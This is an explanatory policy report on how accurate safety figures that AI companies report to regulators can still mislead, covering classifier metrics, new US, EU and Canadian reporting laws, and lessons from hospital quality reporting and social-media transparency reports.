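# Which safety metrics mislead when AI companies report them to regulators

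## What AI companies must report and how an accurate number can mislead

In safety reports, AI companies give regulators or the public figures about harm connected with their systems and about how well their safeguards work. Some of these figures are counts, such as how many times a chatbot pointed a user to a suicide hotline (a crisis referral) or how many safety incidents the company recorded in a year. Others are rates that describe a classifier, a program that screens users' conversations and flags those that look dangerous. For years, publishing such figures was mostly voluntary. California and New York have now passed laws that require some of them, the European Union has its own rules, and Canada's parliament is debating a bill.

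The company that reports a safety number almost always runs the system that produces it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders cannot tell from it whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Companies could lie, but the main worry is probably that an accurate figure can still give a regulator the wrong idea of how safe a product is, in large part because of simple arithmetic.

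### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations in a day, and 10 of them are dangerous (for example, the user is planning to hurt someone). A classifier screens all 1,000 and flags 12, of which 8 are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 986 | 990 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous items that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 4 of 990, or about 0.4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, 8 of 12, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all items that are dangerous, 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Each of these measures has a different denominator.

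Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful ones and 4 harmless ones. The company can correctly report a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged. A critic can also correctly say that a third of the alarms are false, which means the classifier's precision is only 67%. Plain accuracy, the share of all conversations sorted correctly, is more misleading than either. The classifier's accuracy is 99.4%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.0% with a recall of zero, meaning it would miss every harmful conversation.

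Precision also depends on something that has little to do with the quality of the classifier. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. With *r* = 0.8, *f* = 4/990 and *b* = 0.01, the formula gives the same 67%. If only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones. The same classifier catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 4,040 others, so precision drops to about 2% even though recall is unchanged. Two companies with identical classifiers can therefore report very different precision because a larger share of one company's conversations are dangerous.

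Companies can measure precision more easily than recall. Staff can calculate precision by reading the 12 flagged conversations and counting how many are dangerous. Recall also depends on the two dangerous conversations that the classifier missed, which are among 988 that nobody had a reason to open. To find them, someone has to read all 988 or estimate the misses from a random sample, which has to be large because only about one in 500 conversations is a miss. Companies often measure recall on a test set instead, a collection of examples whose correct labels they already know, but the result may differ from recall on live traffic.

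A bare count is even less informative. Twelve flags in a day are as consistent with 10 dangerous conversations as with 500. Yet most of the numbers the law now requires AI developers and chatbot operators to report are bare counts.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Law | What the company reports | To whom | Public? | Who checks it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals; protocols for suicidal users | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes | No check in the reporting section | Mandated, from July 2027 |
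| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from in-house use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised aggregates, from 2027 | The same office reviews incident reports | Mandated, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents due within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only anonymised aggregates, from 2028 | The same office reviews incident reports | Mandated, from January 2027 |
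| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents; under the Code, a report on each model's risks and safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office | Mostly not; some summaries | The AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations | Incidents mandated; the Code is voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act | Content removals, user notices, accuracy and error indicators for automated moderation | The public | Yes | Independent auditors, yearly, for the largest services | Mandated |
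| Canada's Bill C-34 | User reports, effectiveness of safeguards, police referrals | A new Digital Safety Commission | Yes | The Commission; accredited researchers could see the data | Proposed |
| No specific law | Recall and false-positive rate of safety classifiers | Readers of model cards | If the company chooses | Nobody, unless the company invites an evaluator | Voluntary |

Regulators need to know a classifier's recall to tell how much harm gets past it, but reporting recall is mostly voluntary. The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring it. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but the Act does not name recall. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier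 model, but it does not prescribe a metric for those results. Developers may include the summaries in a model card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

SB 243, which applies to companion chatbots, requires the least detailed count of all. From 1 July 2027, an operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22603*), which should make 2026 the first year counted. The reports go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. That bill, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’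 social media*).

Adam's Law requires independent audits of chatbot operators, with the findings going to the state's Attorney General, according to *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release on the bill's passage. The audits may not close the gap in SB 243. The summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only a new chapter and an amendment to section 22602, so the neighbouring section, which contains the referral count, appears unchanged. Auditors will examine whether operators comply with the new child-safety rules, but it is unclear whether any of them will recount the referrals.

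SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with rarer and larger harms from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from California's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. New York has the same arrangement, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts the companies' reports from public-records requests.

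New York's system for enforcing the RAISE Act is very new. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November, the Attorney General created a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office must review every incident report that a developer files, but it is hard to say yet how thorough those reviews will be. Another state law, Illinois SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

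The EU has two separate regimes. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies may sign the July 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code adds deadlines and requires reports on individual models. The older Digital Services Act binds online platforms and search engines rather than AI developers as such.

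Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require each regulated chatbot operator to publish a digital safety plan, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the law firm Osler's summary of the bill as introduced in June. The plan would include statistics on any police referrals, meaning reports about a user that a company sends to law enforcement on its own initiative. The bill is not law. On 5 December 2026 it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass the House.

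The plan would also include an inventory of the electronic data behind it, and the Commission could order an operator to give researchers access to that data, which would let an outsider recompute a published figure. The Commission would verify compliance through inspections and investigations as well as through the plans, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), another law firm's bulletin, notes that the bill does not settle how often operators must report. The law professor Michael Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. An operator that started counting today would have to guess at some of the definitions.

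### Four ways an accurate number misleads

The definition of "dangerous" can change the figure a company reports. In the example of 1,000 conversations, suppose the user states a plan outright in 6 of the 10 dangerous ones and only hints at one in the other 4. If the classifier catches all 6 stated plans and 2 of the 4 hints, its recall is 80%. A company that defines "dangerous" as "states a plan" can truthfully report 100%. Legislators also choose definitions. New York's act counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

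Companies also differ in how hard they look for problems. A second company with the same traffic and classifier might also pay people to read every conversation. It would report all 10 dangerous conversations, while the first company would report only the 8 its classifier caught. The second company's product would then look more dangerous because the company checked more carefully. Health researchers call this surveillance bias, where whoever looks harder for a problem finds more of it and so reports worse numbers.

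The same effect can occur under incident reporting laws. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to section 1422 as published by the New York State Senate. A developer with weak monitoring may never learn enough to trigger the deadline, so it can report zero incidents without missing one.

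Selective reporting means choosing what to count, test or publish so that accurate figures give a favourable picture, and it can work through luck alone. If a classifier's true recall is 80%, the chance that it catches every case in a test of 10 dangerous conversations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a company runs ten such tests, independent of one another, and publishes the best result, the chance that it reports 100% recall is 1 − 0.893¹⁰, or about 68%. A regulator can account for this only if it knows how many tests the company ran. New York's requirement to summarise assessment results may help, although a developer can redact trade secrets and security details. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the original information for five years.

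Finally, companies change their behaviour to suit the metric. If a regulator begins to reward high recall, the company can lower the classifier's threshold until it flags 500 of the 1,000 conversations, including all 10 dangerous ones. Recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to 2%. Staff who used to read 12 flagged conversations carefully now have 500 to read and will probably skim them.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described this pattern in 1975 when writing about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply. Goodhart's law, in its original form, holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

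Campbell's law comes from a 1976 paper by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, police under pressure to bring the crime rate down left some offences unrecorded and classed others as less serious than they were.

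Campbell's law makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's. Goodhart's law predicts that once a regulator judges companies by their number of crisis referrals, that number will stop tracking how many users are in crisis. Campbell's law also predicts that the treatment of those users will get worse, for instance because a chatbot shows the hotline notice at every mention of sadness and people learn to scroll past it.

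### Gaming and honest misreading

A figure in a report can mislead because the company gamed it or because the regulator honestly misread it, and the figure can be the same in both cases. A company games a figure when someone there picks a definition, a test set or a threshold because of how the result will look. A regulator can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures that nobody manipulated, as when an official sees 8 dangerous conversations at one company and 10 at another and opens an inquiry into the second.

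It is often hard to tell from outside whether a misleading number is deliberate or innocent. Publishing one test out of ten is hard to do by accident. Differences in detection effort are usually innocent, since companies differ in size and budget, but a company can also look less because it would rather not know. Intent is hardest to judge when the number depends on a definition. A company may count only stated plans because the people who label its data agree on those far more often than on hints. That is a legitimate reason, but the choice also raises the company's reported recall.

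Penalties can, at best, deter companies from gaming metrics. New York's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Bill C-34 would make false or misleading statements an offence, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, and Osler notes a due diligence defence. Both exceptions seem fair, but they mean that a company that honestly reports a misleading number will normally go unpunished, and fining it would not make the number more informative.

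A regulator is less likely to misread a count if the company also reports the denominator, the definition it used, and how hard it looked for cases. The law can prevent this. SB 243, for example, limits the operator's report to the listed items, which don't include the number of users or conversations. A count reported alone is still somewhat useful if the regulator compares it with the same company's earlier counts, because definitions and methods tend to vary less within one company than across an industry. That comparison is no longer valid once the company retrains its classifier or changes the threshold, so the regulator also needs the dates of those changes.

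## Hospital quality reporting

Most reporting duties for AI companies are too new to have produced much data. Hospitals, however, have reported figures about their own safety for more than thirty years, often because a law required it and sometimes with money or managers' jobs at stake. Researchers can check many of those figures against records that the reporting hospital does not control, such as insurance claims and patient surveys. Their studies show fairly well how self-reported safety figures go wrong and, in some cases, how large the errors are.

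### Risk adjustment and the New York report cards

In December 1990, New York's Department of Health began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied how these "report cards" affected patients in the two states.

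A raw death rate is unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients, so states adjust it for risk. Analysts start with a statistical model that estimates how age and existing illnesses change the chance of dying. The model then gives each of a surgeon's patients a predicted probability of death, and the average of those probabilities is the surgeon's expected death rate. The state combines this with the observed rate, using a formula that *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* sets out:

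$$\text{risk-adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{expected rate}} \times \text{statewide rate}$$

Suppose the statewide death rate is 2%, and 6 of a surgeon's 200 patients die. The model puts half of the patients at a 1% risk of death and the other half at 5%, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5 = 6. The observed and expected rates are both 3%, so the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 2%, the same as the state average.

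Adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives hospitals a second number to manipulate, the expected rate. A hospital can hardly hide a death on the operating table, but the expected rate depends on what the hospital records about its patients' health and on which patients the surgeon accepts. The table shows how the same surgeon's score changes in two hypothetical cases.

| | Patients | Deaths | Expected deaths | Risk-adjusted rate |
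|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.0% |
| Hospital records lung disease in 20 more patients, which moves them from 1% to 5% risk | 200 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.8% |
| Surgeon turns away 10 frail patients whose true risk is 20% but whom the model rates at 5% | 190 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5% |

Surgical skill is the same in all three rows. The hospital may even be telling the truth in the second row, if the 20 patients have lung disease and nobody recorded it before.

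Something like the second row seems to have happened in New York. In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out that recorded risk factors jumped among the state's bypass patients soon after reporting began, and they attributed a substantial part of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths to the fuller records. If every hospital records more risk factors at the same pace and the state refits its model each year, the effect mostly cancels out when the state compares surgeons. The effect remains when analysts compare patients from different years under a single model, which is the usual way to judge whether care has improved.

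Dranove and colleagues looked for the behaviour in the third row. They used claims from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to measure how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the year before admission, which surgeons could not influence. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. As a check, they did the same for everyone who arrived at a hospital with a heart attack, because hospitals have little choice over which emergency patients they admit, whereas most bypass operations are elective.

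Between 1990 and 1994, the earlier spending of bypass patients fell by 7.0% in the two report-card states, compared with 1.6% in neighbouring states and no change across all other states. Heart-attack patients got slightly sicker everywhere, at much the same rate. In a fuller statistical model, the report cards accounted for a roughly 4 to 5% drop in how ill bypass patients were. Surgeons in the two states also did more bypass operations on heart-attack patients, but all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

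Surgeons may select patients because the model underrates the risk of frail ones, but they also have other reasons. Dranove and colleagues argue that weaker surgeons benefit from easy cases because nearly all surgeons do well on them, which makes weak surgeons hard to identify. Bypass deaths are also rare enough that one unlucky case can push a surgeon to the bottom of the rankings, so a cautious surgeon may refuse a risky patient even if the risk adjustment is right on average. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

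### Whether the report cards improved care

There is also a serious case for the report cards. New York's bypass deaths fell faster than the national average, and by 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate in the country among patients aged 65 or older, according to *Cardiac Care*, California Healthline's news summary of one of the favourable studies. Some badly rated hospitals changed how they worked. A 2006 study by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that surgeons with low grades were more likely to retire or stop practising, according to the medical news site MDedge. The study found no sign that patients or insurers moved to better-rated hospitals, though an earlier one had found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

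Dranove and colleagues object that the favourable studies count deaths only among people who had the operation. That death rate will fall if surgeons turn away the sickest patients, even if those patients then die without surgery. When Dranove's team counted all elderly heart-attack patients instead, they found higher costs and worse health outcomes overall, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

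The evidence that surgeons selected patients is stronger than the evidence of net harm. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the estimated rise in average mortality as statistically marginal. The study that produced this estimate also found a benefit, since sicker heart-attack patients increasingly ended up at teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. Elsewhere, public reporting may have had very little effect. The review includes a study of Cleveland, where hospitals' results were public and deaths fell at about the same rate as in the rest of Ohio.

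### Targets and recorded times in England

From 2001, the Department of Health gave each English hospital and ambulance service a yearly star rating, based largely on a few key targets, and managers of poor performers risked dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with what inspectors, auditors and patients found.

One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. After it became a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

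The recorded times can be used to test that improvement. If crews simply drive faster, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, with no spike at eight minutes. Inspectors found such a spike at some services, which strongly suggests that someone had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" times in this way. Services also differed in when they started the clock and in which calls they classed as life-threatening. Some put under 10% of emergency calls in that category and others over 50%, so two services that both reported 75% within eight minutes could be describing different sets of patients.

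Hospitals had a similar target of four hours for emergency departments, and Bevan and Hood compared the official figure with surveys of patients. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients can misremember a wait, and the two surveys may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that waits did get shorter and were still longer than hospitals reported.

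Some of the tactics left every recorded time accurate. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Campbell's law predicts this kind of damage. A regulator who saw only the figure for new appointments would have thought the service was improving.

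Deliberate falsification seems to have been less common than error. Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But no one audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

The other countries of the United Kingdom had similar health services but no star ratings, so they provide a partial check on whether England's improvement was real. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. False records are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so a target can apparently improve a service while also corrupting its statistics. Gwyn Bevan, who co-wrote the earlier paper, later argued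 in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS* (2009) that the targets had brought real improvements.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

A hospital can also look worse because it checks its patients more carefully. After major surgery, some patients develop blood clots in the legs or lungs. Many of these clots cause no obvious symptoms, so whether a hospital finds them depends partly on how often it orders ultrasounds or other scans. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether differences in scanning distorted a clot rate that US hospitals already published and that Medicare was about to link to payment.

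The study used Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. It sorted the hospitals into four equal groups by how often they scanned for clots, then compared the groups' risk-adjusted clot rates.

| | Lowest-scanning quarter | Highest-scanning quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |

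The clot rate rose with the scanning rate across the four groups of hospitals. The group that scanned most did about five times as many scans as the group that scanned least and recorded 2.7 times as many clots.

Another possible explanation is that some hospitals scan more because more of their patients have clots, and risk adjustment corrects for only part of this. But the study also found that hospitals with more accreditations and similar marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% of the time in the top quarter, 93.3% in the bottom one) and yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). If the clot rate measured safety, hospitals with better prevention should have recorded fewer clots. The figures in the table also weaken the alternative explanation. The lowest-scanning hospitals recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans and the highest-scanning ones about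 8, as we would expect if doctors at the highest-scanning hospitals were also scanning patients with weaker symptoms.

Paying hospitals according to their clot rates would penalise those that look for clots, and the easiest way for a hospital to improve its score would be to stop looking. Publishing the scan rate next to the clot rate would at least alert readers to the problem, but they would still not know how many clots the low-scanning hospitals had missed.

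### Readmission penalties

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients come back within 30 days more often than a risk model predicts. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's base payments to 3%. The programme initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Critics soon suspected hospitals of avoiding the penalty by keeping returning patients in observation units, where a stay does not count as a readmission.

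Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016) examined the claim in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, using Medicare data from 3,387 hospitals. They compared the year starting in October 2007 with the year ending in May 2015.

| Share of patients within 30 days of discharge | 2007–08 | 2014–15 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, penalised conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% | −3.7 |
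| Readmitted, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% | −2.2 |
| In observation, penalised conditions | 2.6% | 4.7% | +2.1 |
| In observation, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% | +1.7 |

*The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the journal from Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), compared the rise in observation stays with the fall in readmissions and disputed the original study's conclusion that the two were unrelated. The rise is more than half as large as the fall, which at first sight seems to support their objection.

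The timing supports Zuckerman and colleagues. Observation stays were already rising before Congress created the programme in March 2010, and their growth barely changed afterwards, while readmissions for the penalised conditions began falling about six times as fast. If hospitals were relabelling patients, those with the largest rise in observation stays should also have had the largest fall in readmissions, but the authors found no significant correlation across 2,936 hospitals. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) compared heart-failure patients who returned just before and just after the 30-day limit, and also found no overall evidence of relabelling.

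*The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* later noted that Zuckerman and colleagues counted observation stays when a patient returned, but left patients whose first visit was an observation stay out of the denominator. The official rate also excludes these patients. Over several years up to 2015, the share of them who came back rose from 10.9% to 14.8%, while the share of inpatients who came back fell from 17.8% to 15.5%, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. Hospitals probably did not relabel many returning patients, but the official rate still makes hospital care as a whole look better than it is.

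Coding was a bigger problem. Between the law's passage and the first penalties, Medicare changed its electronic claim form so that hospitals could list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker on paper, which raised their expected readmission rate and lowered the risk-adjusted rate (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019, *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*). Correcting for the new form removes nearly half of the apparent improvement, according to *Reduced readmissions credited to HRRP overstated* (Mathias, 2019), a summary for managers of operating rooms. The mechanism was the same as in New York, but here a change to a form was enough to trigger it, without any intent by hospitals.

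Ody and colleagues also question the comparison between penalised and other conditions. The penalised conditions started from a higher rate, so the same proportional improvement would be larger in percentage points. In the table above, readmissions fell by 3.7 points for penalised conditions and 2.2 for the others, but as proportions of the starting rates the falls were about 17% and 14%, a much smaller difference. After adjusting for both problems, Ody and colleagues could no longer distinguish the decline for penalised conditions from the decline in their comparison groups. Either the penalties did little, or they led hospitals to reduce readmissions of every kind. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that risk-adjusted rates continued to fall after 2014, but it also treats the share of the decline due to coding as an open question.

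### Harm that never enters the tally

All of these figures start from events that somebody wrote down, and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how many events are missed. Its reviewers took a random sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and read their medical records for signs that treatment had harmed them. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those cases.

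*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of patient harm. All 189 hospitals had such a system, and administrators relied on it heavily. Staff did not think of most of the missed events as something to report. Another quarter of all harm events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

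The office repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (HHS OIG, July 2025). Reviewers found 299 harmful events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. Hospitals had missed 49%, compared with 86% in the earlier study.

The 2012 and 2025 figures measure different things, so some of the large apparent improvement between them may come from a wider definition of a captured event. The inspector general's office treats the change as a sign of improvement, but the 2012 study counted only incident reports, while the 2025 study also counted hospitals' other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that most of the events hospitals captured in the later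 study came from reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients. It was unclear whether hospitals had captured a further 16% of events.

Definitions also explain many of the misses. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital used a narrow definition.

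Even fewer events reached regulators. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94, and they reported five. States should have received eight reports and got one. Two of the seven missing reports concerned events that had contributed to a patient's death. HHS OIG attributes much of this to confusion about the rules. One hospital, for example, did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although the records showed that it had developed more than three days after admission. Medicare checks some of the quality data that hospitals submit, but checking submitted cases cannot reveal those a hospital never recorded.

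### What carries over to AI companies

Surveillance bias probably carries over most directly to AI companies, as in the earlier example of the company that pays people to read every conversation. The equivalent of a scan rate would be the number of conversations the company screened and the number people read.

The missed-harm studies are just as relevant, because AI companies also decide what counts as an incident. Nurses and doctors are trained to recognise harm, and they still left most of it out of the incident systems. An engineer who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice may well regard it as a known weakness of the model, much as hospital staff dismissed harm that they considered an expected complication. The regulator should also be suspicious of reported times. If companies themselves record when New York's 72-hour reporting period began, it should look for reports that cluster just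 before the deadline.

AI companies do not yet have to adjust their safety figures for risk. A fair comparison between chatbots would require it, since a companion app for lonely teenagers will have more suicidal users than a coding assistant. But the company would supply the information about its users. Like the surgeons, it could record more of them as vulnerable, which would make its results look better than expected, or it could block vulnerable users altogether. Dranove and colleagues could detect selection because Medicare held data on heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery. No public body holds comparable data on people whom an AI company has blocked.

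The findings that depend on following people over time are much harder to reproduce for chatbots. Medicare's records show whether a patient returned to any hospital within a year, or died. A chatbot's operator usually cannot tell whether a user called the hotline the chatbot suggested, and may not know who the user is. Regulators therefore have to rely on counts of what the chatbot did, which are closer to a hospital's rate of preventive treatment than to its death rate. The clot study gives reason for caution about such measures, because the best and worst hospitals differed by only about two percentage points in their rates of preventive treatment.

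There are also far fewer AI companies than hospitals to compare. Bilimoria and colleagues could divide 2,786 hospitals into quarters, and researchers could compare England's health service with three neighbouring ones that had no star ratings. A handful of companies offer the leading AI models, and they often release the same product everywhere at once, so a regulator will rarely have a good control group.

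Chatbots are easier to check than hospitals in one respect, because a chat log contains the whole conversation, if the company keeps it, and not only what staff chose to write, as a medical record does. An outside reviewer with a random sample of logs could count the dangerous conversations that the company missed, as the inspector general's reviewers did with harm in hospitals. The reviewer still could not see what happened to the user afterward.

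## Content moderation transparency reports

Social media platforms, like chatbot operators, hold records of nearly everything their users post. They have published figures about harmful content for years, first voluntarily and later under German and EU law. Most of these figures count the platform's own actions, such as complaints handled or posts removed. The number of hateful posts removed could double in a year because the platform got better at finding them, because users posted twice as many, or because the platform widened its definition of hate speech.

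### Complaint counts in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish a report on complaints every six months. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) compared the totals for the first year.

| Complaints under the NetzDG | January–June 2018 | July–December 2018 |
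|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 |

Facebook had the most users of the three and by far the fewest complaints. Heldt traces the gap to the design of the complaint forms. YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for flagging posts. On Facebook, the button beside a post offered only categories from the company's own rules, such as nudity or harassment. To complain under the NetzDG, a user had to find a separate form, which Facebook linked next to its legal notice. The form also carried a warning that false statements could be punishable, which may have deterred some people.

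In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, partly because its transparency report covered only a fraction of the complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). Many users probably reported illegal posts with the ordinary report button, and Facebook left those complaints out of its total. The office also considered the number of removals incomplete. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law but that the law "lacks clarity" (DW, *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*, 2019). That objection had some merit, since the law required a complaint procedure that was easy to recognise and reach but did not require platforms to build it into their existing menus.

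Facebook later moved the form, which provides a rough test of Heldt's explanation. In the second half of 2020 it began putting a link to the form beside each post, and by the first half of 2021 everyone in Germany had the link. In those six months Facebook received 77,671 complaints, according to its *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021), about 88 times as many as in the first half of 2018. Some of the increase may reflect more illegal posts or greater awareness of the law, but neither is likely to have grown 88-fold.

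Canada's Bill C-34 would create the same problem for chatbots, because operators would have to publish figures on user reports. An operator with a hard-to-find report button would appear to have a safer product. The regulator would need to know where the button is and whether the total includes complaints made in other ways.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database whenever they remove or restrict something a user posted. Each statement gives the grounds for the decision and indicates whether software detected the post or made the decision. The platforms also publish periodic transparency reports summarising these decisions, so researchers can compare the two without access to a company's systems.

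Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared eight social media platforms' transparency reports with the 353 million entries they sent to the database in the first 100 days after it opened in September 2023. The largest discrepancies were at X, formerly Twitter. X's transparency report listed about 2 million actions against accounts and 56,000 against posts in 54 days, but the company sent only 466,000 entries to the database in 100 days. According to the report, automated systems took 74% of the actions against accounts. In the database, X marked every decision as made without automation, yet dated every decision the same day as the offending post, a combination the researchers found very implausible.

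Other platforms' reports also conflicted with their database entries. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automated, while its database entries implied 95%. Facebook and Instagram reported tens of millions of automatic removals but marked no database entries as fully automated. Meta, which owns both, may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check the software's accuracy, even though no person takes part in individual decisions. The reports and the database covered periods that only partly overlapped, but that seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

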